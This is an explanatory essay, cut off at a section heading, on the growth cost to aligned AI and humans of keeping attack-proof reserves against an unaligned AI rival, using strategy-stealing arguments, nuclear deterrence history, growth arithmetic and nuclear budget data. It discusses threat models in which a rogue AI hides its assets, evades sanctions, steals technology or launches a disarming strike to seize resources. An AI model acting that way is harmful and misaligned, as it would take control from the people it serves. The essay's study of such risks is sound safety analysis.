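# The growth cost of hardened reserves held by aligned AI

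## Why an aligned AI might keep reserves, and what it gives up

The growth cost of a hardened reserve is the share of the world's resources that humans, and the AI systems that act for them, would lose by keeping part of what they own safe from attack instead of using all of it to grow. The idea comes from AI safety research on scenarios with several powerful AI systems. Some of these systems are aligned, meaning they do what the humans they work for want. At least one is unaligned and gathers resources for goals that humans do not share. Each side has a stock of chips, power stations, factories and money, which it can use to make more.

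The aligned side, humans and their AIs together, may be much larger than its rival, but it could still lose nearly everything in a single surprise attack. An aligned AI that took this danger seriously might hide, duplicate or fortify some of its assets. But chips locked in a vault can't help build factories, and a rival that keeps no reserves can put everything it has into growth. Over a long enough period, the aligned side might lose its lead as a result.

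### The strategy-stealing assumption

The argument that the majority would otherwise keep its lead is that it could copy the minority's strategies. Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano hopes that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving human ends. His hope rests on the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of about the same size has an analogous strategy that wins them about as much flexible influence. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later what to use the influence for, which they need because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that only wants paperclips already does.

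"Stealing" a strategy here just means copying it, which looks easiest when the strategy is to get rich. An aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does, except that the money goes into a different account.

Christiano takes the formal argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In Taylor's game, n players each choose an action and then receive shares of a fixed total of 1. The shares may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor proves that if a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, then for any policy the other players follow, the coalition has a policy that earns it at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation.

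The proof splits the majority into k − 1 groups, each as big as the rival coalition, and lets each group pick its moves independently, the same way the rival does. Since nothing then distinguishes these groups from the rival, they all expect the same share as it does, and the rival's expected share is at most 1/k. With k = 100, this gives Christiano's picture of 99 human groups that each do as well as the one AI.

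The theorem is limited because the majority has to know the rival's policy to copy it. Taylor also points out that in the real world a good move depends on a player's position, so it is not obvious what copying another player's move would mean. The bound is also tight, since a reader of the post found games in which a coalition of almost two thirds of the players cannot get more than half of the total.

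The proof's guarantee comes entirely from the majority copying its rival's policy. If the majority holds a tenth of its resources in reserve instead of using them for growth, while the rival holds back nothing, it is no longer copying that policy and the theorem doesn't cover it.

Christiano thinks the assumption is a good enough approximation that people can act as if it were strictly true and then study the ways it fails. He lists eleven of these, and he worries most that people may learn to build smart AIs without learning to build aligned ones. Reserves are not on the list, although its last item, the resources that humans spend on things other than the long-run future, is similar. He also notes that a large majority can often just stop a minority from doing something bad, so it need not rely on copying.

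### The ability to strike second

The aligned side has a reason to keep a reserve when it and its rival differ in how well they can launch surprise attacks or how exposed they are to them. In Taylor's symmetric game, each of the 99 groups is as good at surprise attacks as the rival AI and as exposed to them, so the aligned side could copy its rival completely and keep nothing back. But Taylor concedes that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. A society's data centres and power stations are also at known addresses, while a runaway AI might be running on rented servers anywhere.

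Nuclear strategists faced a version of this problem in the 1950s. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written for the RAND Corporation, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depends on how many weapons would still work after an attack, which can be close to zero however many there were before it. Many Western commentators at the time assumed that two nuclear powers would deter each other more or less automatically. One journalist had claimed that ten old bombers with ten hydrogen bombs could hold off an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything short of the bomb crater itself, the chance of one of them surviving the attack aimed at it would be around one in a million.

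He also thought that the two sides in such a contest face unequal uncertainty, because the attacker chooses when to strike and a closed state can hide its forces much better than a democracy can. Both points apply fairly well to an open human society facing a hidden AI.

Strategists now speak of a secure second-strike capability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Nikita Lalwani defined it as a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. This requires a substantial part of the state's forces to survive anything the adversary might try. A disarming strike is an attack that leaves no substantial part of those forces intact. In a contest between AIs, "disarming strike" needs a slightly broader meaning that covers any attack that destroys everything its victim could use to rebuild or retaliate.

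Researchers disagree on whether a threat of retaliation would change an AI's behaviour. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on the future of defence planning, questions whether it would. Deterrence needs an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour in response, and an AI that can replicate and secure its own computing power and energy may have little to fear from sanctions, lawsuits or even force. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion using a small model in which a misaligned AI wants zinc that humans own. The AI first buys or steals the zinc, and the humans then decide whether to punish a theft at a cost to themselves. If the threat of punishment is credible, the AI does better by buying, so it obeys the law however little it cares about people.

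These two papers conflict less than they seem to. The zinc model assumes an AI too weak to escape sanctions, while the defence paper considers one strong enough to do so. A disarming strike is one way for an AI to become able to escape sanctions, because it removes whoever would have imposed them. A reserve that survives the strike would therefore help keep the zinc model's assumption true, at least for an AI that has something to lose.

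A reserve can also be used for rebuilding, which requires no theory of how the rival thinks. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence, argued that AIs lost in a war can be restored from backups, and that a surviving 1% might be enough to rebuild everything. The commenter meant this as a reason an AI might be willing to risk war, but it is equally a reason for an aligned AI to make sure it has a surviving 1%.

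### Three ways of holding back

States have protected their nuclear forces by hardening them, concealing them and having more than they need, as Lieber and Press (2017) describe in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. In a growth race, it is more useful to sort reserves by how the assets are used while they are held, because that determines how much growth the AI gives up.

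The aligned side can leave assets idle, for example by storing switched-off AI chips in a warehouse at an address no outsider knows. The owner gives up everything the chips would have produced, and the chips become outdated as manufacturers release better ones.

Or it can duplicate them. A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and an aligned AI could keep copies of its weights in many places for little more than the price of storage. Businesses already do this with their data. A war tested the practice in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two data centres of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. By September, according to Connor Martin in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Amazon had given up on restoring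 data that customers had stored only at two of these sites. Most customers had nonetheless started up again in other regions, from backups or from data they could still reach. Keeping backups had not stopped them from using the originals to earn money before the attacks. But weights do nothing without chips to run them on, so a copy stored under a mountain preserves what an AI has learned but not its computing power.

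Finally, the aligned side can harden assets that stay in use. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Emirates had planned a 5-gigawatt AI project on a single campus of ten square miles outside Abu Dhabi. After Iran's armed forces named the site as a target in the same war, planners began redrawing it as a network of smaller sites across the country. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) lists the protections under discussion, including underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, air defences and, for the most sensitive military work, chambers inside mountains. Reuters, which broke the story, could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how much it would add to the cost. The enemy in this case is a state, but the engineering would be much the same against an AI. A buried data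 centre can still train models, but its owner gives up whatever else the money for the digging and the concrete would have bought.

A hardened reserve consists of assets that their owner hides, duplicates or protects so that they survive an attack. Working assets are those whose output goes back into growth. The reserve share, written h, is the fraction of total assets kept out of reinvestment. The size of the hardened reserve and the reserve share can differ widely. A side that buried all its data centres and kept them running would have an enormous hardened reserve but an h only slightly above zero.

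### What a reserve costs

The opportunity cost of using an asset one way is the value of the best other use its owner passes up. Wohlstetter used a version of this idea when he wrote that some weapons systems can be made to survive only at a prohibitive price, so a given budget buys very few of them. The opportunity cost of keeping the chips in the warehouse is the work they would have done.

In a growing economy, leaving an asset idle forfeits more than its current output, because that output would have been turned into new assets with output of their own. The owner of a chip that sits idle today also loses the later chips it would have helped pay for.

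How much growth an owner gives up by keeping a reserve depends heavily on how they manage it. Suppose two sides start with 100 units each, and assets grow in proportion to what their owner reinvests. The rival reinvests everything and doubles its assets ten times, reaching 102,400. The aligned side locks away 10 units on the first day and never adds to them. Its other 90 units also double ten times, so it finishes with 92,170, about 90% of the rival's total. This loss is one-off, so the gap would still be about 10% after another ten doublings.

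Suppose instead that the aligned side always keeps a tenth of its assets in the vault. Only the rest grows, so its total grows at nine tenths of the rival's rate and doubles nine times while the rival's doubles ten times. It finishes with 51,200, half of what the rival has. After the rival's next ten doublings, it would have a quarter. Because the loss compounds, even a majority as large as Christiano's would eventually disappear, but it would last for some time. A lead of 99 to 1 that shrinks by half is still 49.5 to 1, or 98% of the total.

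### Where the disagreement lies

Nobody seems to have argued in print how much of its share the aligned side would lose by keeping reserves, or whether the loss is large enough to defeat the hope that a well-resourced majority keeps what it has. That hope comes from Christiano and Taylor, neither of whom discusses reserves. The closest work is probably *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, which is about states and argues that a nuclear deterrent mostly buys time. China has an AI industry and could use that time to renew its deterrent, whereas Russia, which has almost no AI industry, would keep its warheads while the leading economies outgrew it.

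*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models families of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure and so tend to fail together. A family can hedge against such failures by giving up some growth to help humans. It can then grow faster in the long run if it depends on humans to restore it after a failure and they favor the systems that helped them. The model also lets a family invest in restoring itself, which comes closer to a reserve and can replace helping humans if it is productive enough. Lo and Zhao use the model to study when natural selection favors AIs that help people, and they leave open what an aligned side would lose by keeping reserves against an unaligned rival.

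The three positions on the question therefore combine points from several authors, none of whom holds any of the positions in full. The most pessimistic is that the cost compounds, so a side that keeps reserves against a rival that keeps none will see its share shrink for as long as the race goes on. The second draws on nuclear forces and holds that the cost is small, because a deterrent has to be big enough to hurt an attacker but need not take up much of its owner's wealth. The third is that the reserve is worth its cost, because a side without one risks losing everything in a disarming strike, and it is reasonable to accept slower growth to reduce that risk.

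This dispute depends largely on whether the reserve must grow as the rival grows. A fixed reserve of 10 units causes a one-time loss, but the loss compounds if the reserve must always be a tenth of the total. Lieber and Press find that more accurate weapons and better sensors are making nuclear forces harder to protect, which gives some reason to fear the compounding loss. People also disagree about whether hardened and duplicated assets are idle, and so about how far h is below the size of the reserve. The outcome also depends on whether the unaligned rival must hold back as much. A rival that has to fear a disarming strike cannot reinvest everything either, and if it sets aside the same fraction as the aligned side, the two grow at the same rate.

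## The case that reserves cost the aligned side its share

The pessimist's case depends on the reserve staying a constant fraction of what the aligned side owns. Growing slowly is a problem mainly if somebody else grows faster. If humans had the universe to themselves, a late start would lose very little because, as Christiano points out, human decisions can only shift the timing of space colonisation by decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia.

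### How a proportional reserve compounds

Call the aligned side's total assets A and the rival's R, and suppose that a working asset earns the same return, r, whoever owns it. The rival reinvests everything, so it adds rR each year. The aligned side earns a return only on its working assets, (1 − h)A, so it adds r(1 − h)A. It must put a share h of this addition into the vault to keep the reserve from shrinking as a fraction of the total.

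The aligned side therefore grows at (1 − h) times the rival's rate. When the rival has doubled n times, the aligned side has doubled only (1 − h)n times, so the ratio of aligned to rival assets is 2^((1 − h)n) / 2^n = 2^(−hn) times its starting value. This factor does not depend on the return r, so it is the same whether a doubling takes thirty years or a month.

A 5% reserve held over 44 doublings multiplies the aligned side's relative size by 2^(−2.2), or about 0.218. This reduces a lead of 99 to 1 to 21.5 to 1, or 95.6% of the total. An even split becomes 0.218 to 1, which leaves the aligned side with 17.9%. The table repeats the calculation for a very small reserve, a very large one, and a shorter race. Its shares include the reserve itself, as if the aligned side released it on the last day.

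| Reserve share (h) | Doublings (n) | Ratio falls by a factor of | Final share, starting from 99% | Final share, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | 20 | 0.966 | 98.97% | 49.1% |
| 0.25% | 44 | 0.927 | 98.92% | 48.1% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.5 | 98.0% | 33.3% |
| 5% | 44 | 0.218 | 95.6% | 17.9% |
| 30% | 20 | 0.016 | 60.7% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 44 | 0.0001 | 1.0% | 0.01% |

A 99% majority is hard to wear down. With a 5% reserve, the ratio of the aligned side's share to its rival's halves only once every 20 doublings, so it would take about 133 doublings to fall from 99 to 1 to parity. To lose its majority within 44 doublings, the aligned side would have to leave more than about 15% of everything it owned idle. A pessimist can reply that even with a 5% reserve, the rival's share more than quadruples over 44 doublings, from 1% to 4.4%, and that Christiano was hoping to keep at least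 99% of the universe, so the shortfall of 3.4 percentage points would mean losing many galaxies.

Christiano's 99% is also only an example. If the two sides start out equal, the aligned side loses nearly two thirds of its share even with the 5% reserve, and a 30% reserve leaves it with about one part in ten thousand. So the argument is strongest when the aligned side has a modest lead or none, and feels threatened enough to hold a large reserve. It also assumes that the reserve grows in step with everything else.

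In Lo and Zhao's model of AI lineages, a reserve slows growth even more. A lineage that puts a fraction i of its yield into restoring itself after failures has (1 − i) times as many offspring in every normal generation as it would if it invested nothing. If a lineage that invests nothing doubles each generation, then after 44 generations a lineage that invests 5% is only 0.95^44, or about 0.10, times as large, which is roughly half of the 0.218 in the table. The effect is larger because each generation in this model completely replaces the last, so the 5% comes out of the whole stock. In the derivation above, old assets survive from one doubling to the next, and the reserve only slows what the side adds to them. Chips wear out and go out of date within a few years, so the truth for an AI's assets may lie somewhere in between.

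### How many doublings there could be

Humanity's present energy use would have to double about 44 times to equal the whole output of the Sun. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 terawatts. NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun* gives the Sun's luminosity as 3.83 × 10^33 ergs per second, or 3.83 × 10^26 watts. That is about 20 trillion times as much, and 44 doublings multiply a quantity by nearly 18 trillion. An error of a factor of two in either figure would change the count by only one.

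Steady doubling could hardly go on much longer than that. A civilisation that already uses all of the Sun's light has to go to other stars for more, and the speed of light limits how fast it can reach them.

The time 44 doublings would take is much less certain. The Energy Institute reports that global energy demand rose sixfold over the past 75 years, which works out to one doubling every 29 years. At that pace the race would last almost 1,300 years. The world economy grew fourteenfold over the same period, so counting in money rather than energy would give more doublings, and they would come faster.

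Advanced AI could greatly shorten the race. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can automate both mental and physical work. He thinks it might double in weeks at the limits of technology. At one doubling a year, all 44 doublings could happen within a human lifetime.

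An early lead might also settle the race well before the end. Davidson argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by seizing the solar system's unclaimed resources while it is ahead. UCAR's *Meet the Sun* puts the sunlight that reaches the Earth at 173,000 terawatts, less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Humanity would be using that much power after 13 doublings, and the other 31 needed to reach the Sun's full output would have to happen in space.

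Suppose the two sides divided the solar system at that point in proportion to their size. A 5% reserve would have reduced a 99% majority's share by about half a percentage point, but it would have reduced the share of a side that started level from 50% to 39%. Davidson also considers a scramble in which the winner takes nearly everything, so that a country with 60% of world output might get over 90% of the solar system. He leaves open how likely this is. If it happened, a side that had started level and kept even a tiny reserve could enter the scramble slightly behind and lose almost the whole solar system.

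### A loss that happens only once

A single holdback on the first day lowers the ratio towards, but never below, (1 − h) times its starting value. However many doublings follow, a 5% holdback lowers a 99% share no further than 98.95%, and a 50% share no further than 48.7%. A proportional reserve of 5% lowers the share by more than that by the time the rival finishes its second doubling.

This contrast is a good test of the last of the eleven failures on Christiano's list, "other preferences". People care about many things besides the distant future, such as living well now. He imagines an AI that has 1% of the world's resources and spends all of them on influencing the long run, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs on it. Humans then spend 9.9 units to the AI's 1, so the AI has about 9% of the influence, which he rounds to 10%. He calls this a "one-time advantage" and thinks it doesn't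 change the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing.

Whether he is right depends on what humans do with the other nine tenths. If they divide their wealth once, invest a tenth for the long run and never touch that fund, it grows as fast as the AI's assets and the loss happens only once. But people usually spend out of each year's income. If humans consumed nine tenths of what they produced each year and reinvested the rest, their assets would grow at a tenth of the AI's rate. The AI would start with 1% of the total and catch up after its assets had doubled seven or eight times. After 44 doublings, humans would own about a ten-billionth of the total.

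Christiano gets the one-time result by considering only people's preferences about the long run. Someone who cares less about the long run counts for less, like an investor with a smaller stake. That seems reasonable for money spent on holidays, but it does not help with a hardened reserve, because people would keep one for the sake of the long run, and its idle assets therefore belong to the part he considers. He expects short-term preferences to be mostly compatible with defence and with gathering resources, though he says he isn't confident of that. The pessimist objects that defence and gathering resources conflict with each other.

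Wei Dai, a computer engineer best known for his work on cryptography, suggested in the comments on Christiano's post that the one-time claim might be false if people's values are not consistent over time. For example, a person who sincerely plans to start saving next year, but makes the same plan every year, makes a new "single" holdback each time, and these holdbacks compound. Dai also thought that even a one-time advantage could deprive humans of much of the universe's potential value to them.

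Christiano suggests in passing that a majority could reverse the advantage, for example by taxing savers. A tax at rate h on the rival's returns would cut its growth rate to (1 − h)r, the same as the aligned side's, so its lead would stop compounding. Offsetting a 5% reserve would take only a 5% tax, which is low compared with what many countries charge on investment income today.

Collecting the tax is harder. The aligned majority can tax a rival only if it can find the rival's assets and control its behaviour, and it has less reason to keep a reserve against a rival like that. An AI that hides its wealth well enough to plan a surprise attack could probably hide it from a tax office too. The majority might do better to tax things that everyone must buy to grow, such as chips and electricity, and refund its own side. It would also have to act while it was still a majority. If it started with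 a 99% share and kept 30% in reserve, it would have to act within about 22 doublings.

### Why the highest saver ends up with nearly everything

Economists have studied a version of this problem for decades, using models of households that differ in patience. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) studied households that live forever and cannot borrow against their future wages. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital, even if it is only slightly more patient than the others, which live on wages. Humans might not keep their wages if AIs did most of the work.

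Other economists have asked whether markets shift wealth toward people who make good decisions. Blume and Easley (2008) survey this research in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, including their own 1992 result. In that result, traders follow fixed rules for how much of their wealth to save and how to divide their savings among assets. If one trader's rule gives that trader's share of wealth a higher expected growth rate than anyone else's, that trader eventually owns everything. One rule that always qualifies is to save at least as large a fraction as anyone else does and to spread the savings across possible outcomes according to their true probabilities.

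Thrift isn't enough, because a trader also has to bet well. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) combines the two requirements into a score for traders who choose what to save and buy based on their own preferences. The score is the logarithm of the trader's discount factor, which measures patience, minus the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the trader's beliefs, which measures how wrong those beliefs are. Any trader whose score is below the highest loses everything in the long run.

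The score can be used to measure the handicap from a 5% difference in saving. Suppose two traders with logarithmic utility bet on a fair coin every period. One knows that the coin is fair but keeps 5% less of its wealth invested than the other. The two would stay level if the thriftier trader believed that the coin lands heads about 66% of the time. A capable AI is unlikely to make mistakes that large for long.

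These results depend on conditions, some of which matter for a race between AIs. One is that markets are complete, meaning that for every possible event, traders can buy a claim that pays out if it happens. The 2008 survey explains that in incomplete markets, traders with correct beliefs may sensibly save too little to survive, for instance when over-optimistic traders have pushed up asset prices. It reports one example in which the market drives out a patient trader with correct beliefs.

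The 2006 result also requires the economy's total resources to stay within fixed bounds, which fits poorly with a race of 44 doublings. In a growing economy, a trader's long-run share also depends on how quickly its appetite for more falls off. Blume and Easley show that if growth is fast enough, a trader who would otherwise have vanished can end up with nearly everything, as long as its appetite falls off more slowly than its competitors' does. This exception probably works against humans, because most people get less out of a second fortune than the first, while an AI that wants paperclips may value the billionth as much as the first.

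A more basic difference is that traders in these economies can't attack each other, while the aligned AI is worried about an economy where they can. Hardened reserves are pure waste if no attack is possible. If attacks are possible, then under the 1992 rule a trader should put some money into assets that pay out after an attack, in proportion to how likely the attack is. The theory therefore supports the pessimist only as long as no attack comes, or if an attack is too unlikely to be worth preparing for.

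People who expect advanced AI may also start saving far more than they do now. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that compete for control of future AI labour, and their saving rates start at around 80%. Real households would probably save less, because they face borrowing limits and other frictions that the model leaves out. If humans did save close to that much, the failure Christiano describes would mostly go away. A reserve would still slow the growth of their wealth, because saving more doesn't make the assets in it earn a return.

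### Rivals that value growth for its own sake

The comparison with paperclips may understate the rival's advantage, because an AI that wants paperclips has to stop growing at some point and make them. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers value systems with no such stopping point. He calls them "locust-like" because their only goal is to grow and use up resources as fast as possible.

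A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser can behave identically until the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips, so the strategy-stealing assumption works well for them. A locust that reached a new galaxy might burn all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. Neither the utilitarian nor the paperclip maximiser would do that, because both want to make something with the galaxy.

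If a 1% advantage meant a growth rate 1% higher, it would reduce the other side's share about as much as a 1% reserve would, from 50% to 42% after 44 doublings. The slower side could lose more in expansion between galaxies. Both sides set out from the same place, so the faster one would arrive first nearly everywhere. If arriving first is enough to keep a galaxy, the slower one would get only what lies close to home.

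Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from competitive waste that every side would prefer to avoid. Two rivals in an arms race would both rather spend less on weapons and more on other things, so they have a reason to reach an agreement, and he is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them keep it. Locusts have no interest in a deal because they enjoy the arms race.

The same applies to reserves. A paperclip maximiser that feared a disarming strike might agree to mutual limits that let both sides hold smaller reserves. A locust would keep building weapons whatever the aligned side did, so the aligned side would have to keep up its reserve. Carlsmith also mentions less exotic ways for good values to lose. Humans are frail and need protection, a burden an AI competitor doesn't have. Less cautious agents may also have an edge, even when their recklessness is a mistake by their own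 standards. Since a reserve is a form of caution, this last point is close to a general form of the pessimist's argument.

Carlsmith also suspects that competition slowly turns other value systems into locusts. Agents that first want power or growth as a means to something else, but come to value it for its own sake, may win more often and so become more common. If so, it doesn't help much that today's AIs aren't locusts, because a population of unaligned AIs with varied goals and reserves would drift towards the ones that held back least.

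How much this matters depends on whether defence is easier than attack in space. Some of the people Carlsmith talks to are confident that it is, which surprises him. A commenter on the talk put the chance at about 80%, and so guessed that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose only a fifth of the future's expected value. If defence is easy, the aligned side could protect what it has with a smaller reserve, and a faster rival couldn't take it away. Carlsmith tentatively thinks the best futures require a good deal of control over which value systems get to compete, but this also frightens him because the same powers could produce a stagnant or totalitarian world.

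### When growth speeds up

The argument so far assumes that each side grows at a constant rate. In that case, the sides keep their shares if neither holds anything back, and a reserve reduces the share of whichever side keeps it. Davidson thinks that AGI would make growth accelerate, because an economy could turn its output into more AI workers, who would then produce more output. He notes that most economists don't expect a significant speed-up. But if he is right, size becomes an advantage in itself, and the pessimist's conclusion can reverse.

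Davidson's simplest model has no trade and no copying between countries. A country's output at time t is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is its output at the start and k is a constant that is the same for everyone. This follows from supposing that the growth rate is proportional to output, so that a country twice as large grows twice as fast. The formula reaches infinity at t = 1/(kY0), and the larger country gets there sooner. No real economy can do that, so the formula can only describe growth up to some physical limit, but well before the limit the leader could be producing over 99% of the world's output.

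In the model with a reserve, only working assets drive growth. The aligned side has (1 − h)A of them, and each earns a return proportional to that total, so the aligned side's assets grow by k(1 − h)²A² per year, while the rival's grow by kR². The factor (1 − h) appears twice because a reserve reduces both the number of assets that earn a return and the return on each. The aligned side grows faster than its rival, and its lead keeps widening, whenever (1 − h)² times its starting size exceeds the rival's starting size.

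A 99% majority could easily meet this condition. It could idle almost 90% of its assets and still outgrow a rival that idled nothing. With a 5% reserve, it would reach the point where the formula breaks down only about 11% later than with no reserve, and the rival would have grown by about 1% by then. Starting shares could shift. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Even if a rogue AI's share rose from 1% to 8%, though, the aligned side could still idle about 70% of its assets and outgrow it.

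An aligned side with a narrow lead fares much worse. To avoid losing share when growth accelerates, it must start with more than 52.6% if it holds a 5% reserve, or more than 67% if it holds a 30% reserve. Below that threshold, it loses share far faster than it would under steady growth. If the two sides start level and the aligned side keeps a 5% reserve, its share falls to 35% by the time the rival has grown tenfold, and to 9% by the time the rival has grown a hundredfold. Under steady growth, it would still have 47% and 44% at those points.

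One of Davidson's objections to his own model concerns trade, and it bears directly on the aligned side's advantage. Countries that trade extensively grow as a bloc, at a pace set by the bloc's size. If the United States had a quarter of the world's output, it could not outgrow the other three quarters while they traded among themselves. Similarly, a rogue AI that quietly buys and sells in the human economy benefits from that economy's size. To make use of its lead, the aligned side would have to stop trading with its rival or trade only on terms that preserved the lead.

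Davidson is most worried by the objection that a lagging country can copy technology the leader had to invent. This is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of performance rising with computing time, made similar systems much easier to build. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and that this might be extremely hard.

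The pessimist's arithmetic applies again if the rival can copy the aligned side's technology. With perfect copying, a working asset earns the same return on both sides at any moment, even as that return rises. The aligned side then grows at exactly (1 − h) times the rival's rate, and the ratio is multiplied by 2^(−hn) over n doublings. Faster growth only makes the doublings arrive sooner. A majority's size therefore does not protect it if it shares its technology, willingly or not, and an AI that is good at hacking would presumably be good at stealing that technology.

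A rogue AI would find it much harder to steal a semiconductor industry. Davidson notes that no country can make advanced chips alone, and that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. A rival with 1% of the world's resources would suffer more than most, since it would have to buy nearly all its chips from factories that the majority owns. The majority could refuse to sell to the rival if it could tell who was buying.

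## The case that a survivable deterrent is cheap: nuclear force budgets

The force needed to deter an attacker may stay about the same size even as the defender gets richer, whereas the pessimist assumes that the reserve grows in proportion to its owner's total resources. If the force does stay about the same size, the loss happens only once, and nuclear budgets give some idea of how large it might be.

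### What a reserve of fixed size costs

The earlier example of a one-off loss left out the reserve's upkeep, such as paying guards and replacing outdated chips. Suppose the aligned side's assets would grow at rate g if it reinvested everything, and the reserve costs a fixed amount c every year.

The owner could cover this bill forever by setting aside a fund of c/g on the first day. The fund earns g × c/g = c a year, which exactly pays for the reserve, so the fund stays the same size. The rest of the starting assets, A₀ − c/g, grow at the full rate. Paying for the reserve forever therefore costs the owner a one-time c/g from its starting assets.

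The growth equation gives the same answer. Assets A increase by gA − c each year, and the solution is

A(t) = (A₀ − c/g)e^(gt) + c/g.

The last term is the fund, which soon becomes too small to matter. Apart from that term, the side grows as fast as its rival, but from a slightly smaller start.

If a reserve costs a fixed 1% of starting assets each year and assets double yearly (g is about 0.69), paying for it indefinitely is equivalent to losing about 1.4% of starting assets at the outset. If assets grow at 3% a year, the equivalent loss is about a third. Unlike a reserve that grows in proportion to assets, a fixed reserve becomes cheaper with faster growth, because its yearly cost soon becomes small relative to the economy.

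A 99% majority that lost 1.4% of its assets this way would still finish with 98.99% of the total, and one that lost a third would finish with 98.5%. A side that started with half the total would finish with 49.6% in the fast case and 40% in the slow one. But if a side's assets grow at 3% a year and the reserve costs more than 3% of them each year, the side shrinks until it has nothing left.

The relevant figure is the share of its growth that a side spends on its deterrent. If the bill is fixed, the loss as a fraction of starting assets equals that share in the first year. If the bill rises in step with assets, that share is the reserve share, h, and the loss compounds. A bill of 1% of assets a year would then be equivalent to an h of 1.4% in an economy that doubles yearly, and would reduce the aligned side's relative size by about a third over 44 doublings. At 3% growth, the same bill would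 be equivalent to an h of one third, which is ruinous.

### What nuclear-armed states spend

The nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on their arsenals in 2025, according to *Premeditated* (2026), the latest yearly estimate by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). The United States spent $69.2 billion of this, more than the other eight combined.

ICAN also estimates what share of each state's military spending goes to nuclear weapons. Multiplying that share by the military burden (military spending as a share of GDP) gives nuclear spending as a share of GDP. The military burdens in the table come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026), except North Korea's, which SIPRI does not estimate.

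| State | Nuclear spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Share of military spending | Military burden | Nuclear share of GDP | Basis of the spending estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 69.2 | 7% | 3.1% | 0.2% | Budget request and appropriations |
| China | 13.5 | 4% | 1.7% | 0.07% | Assumed share |
| United Kingdom | 12.6 | 14% | 2.4% | 0.3% | Government accounts |
| Russia | 9.5 | 5% | 7.5% | 0.4% | Pre-war share, extrapolated |
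| France | 7.7 | 11% | 2.0% | 0.2% | Defence budget |
| India | 2.8 | 3% | 2.3% | 0.07% | Part of the defence research budget, doubled |
| Pakistan | 1.5 | 10% | 2.9% | 0.3% | Share reported in 2016 |
| Israel | 1.2 | 3% | 7.8% | 0.2% | Assumed share of a peacetime budget |
| North Korea | 0.7 | 6% | 35% | 2% | Assumed shares from 2009 and 2011 |

The nine nuclear arsenals together account for about 4% of world military spending, or 0.1% of world GDP. ICAN calls this spending exorbitant and wants to abolish the weapons, so it has little reason to understate the total.

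Only the American, British and French figures rest mainly on published budgets. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which does budget analysis for Congress, separately estimates American spending at $65.9 billion for 2025, within about 5% of ICAN's figure.

China publishes no reliable figures on its nuclear spending, so ICAN assumes that it is 4% of military spending, based on estimates from 2011 and 2020. Because ICAN applies the same 4% every year, its figures can't show whether China's growing arsenal is taking up a larger share of the military budget. Even a large error in the 4% wouldn't change the conclusion that deterrents are cheap. If China spent as large a share of its military budget on nuclear weapons as Britain does, its arsenal would still cost less than 0.25% of GDP.

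Russia's figure is less certain. ICAN used to estimate Russia's nuclear spending as 13% of its military spending, the share SIPRI had estimated for 2010 and 2016. Russia's military spending rose sharply after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and ICAN reasoned that nearly all the extra money went to conventional forces. It now starts from 13% of the 2021 total and adds 6% a year, the rate at which the Russian budget line for the "nuclear weapons complex" grew between 2021 and 2022.

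ICAN's reasoning is sensible, but the growth rate comes from one year and one part of the programme. If the old 13% still held, Russia would have spent about $25 billion in 2025, or 1% of its GDP. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to determine the true figure, because SIPRI estimates that Russia classified around 79% of its national defence budget that year.

North Korea stands out in the table, spending about 2% of national income on some 60 warheads. This is also the weakest estimate, because ICAN multiplies a South Korean think tank's 2009 figure for the military burden by a 2011 guess at the nuclear share. Even if the true figure is half that, North Korea's burden is several times America's. A deterrent seems to have a minimum cost, which takes up a larger share of a small economy. An aligned side with 99% of the world's resources would be more like America or China.

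### The rising American bill

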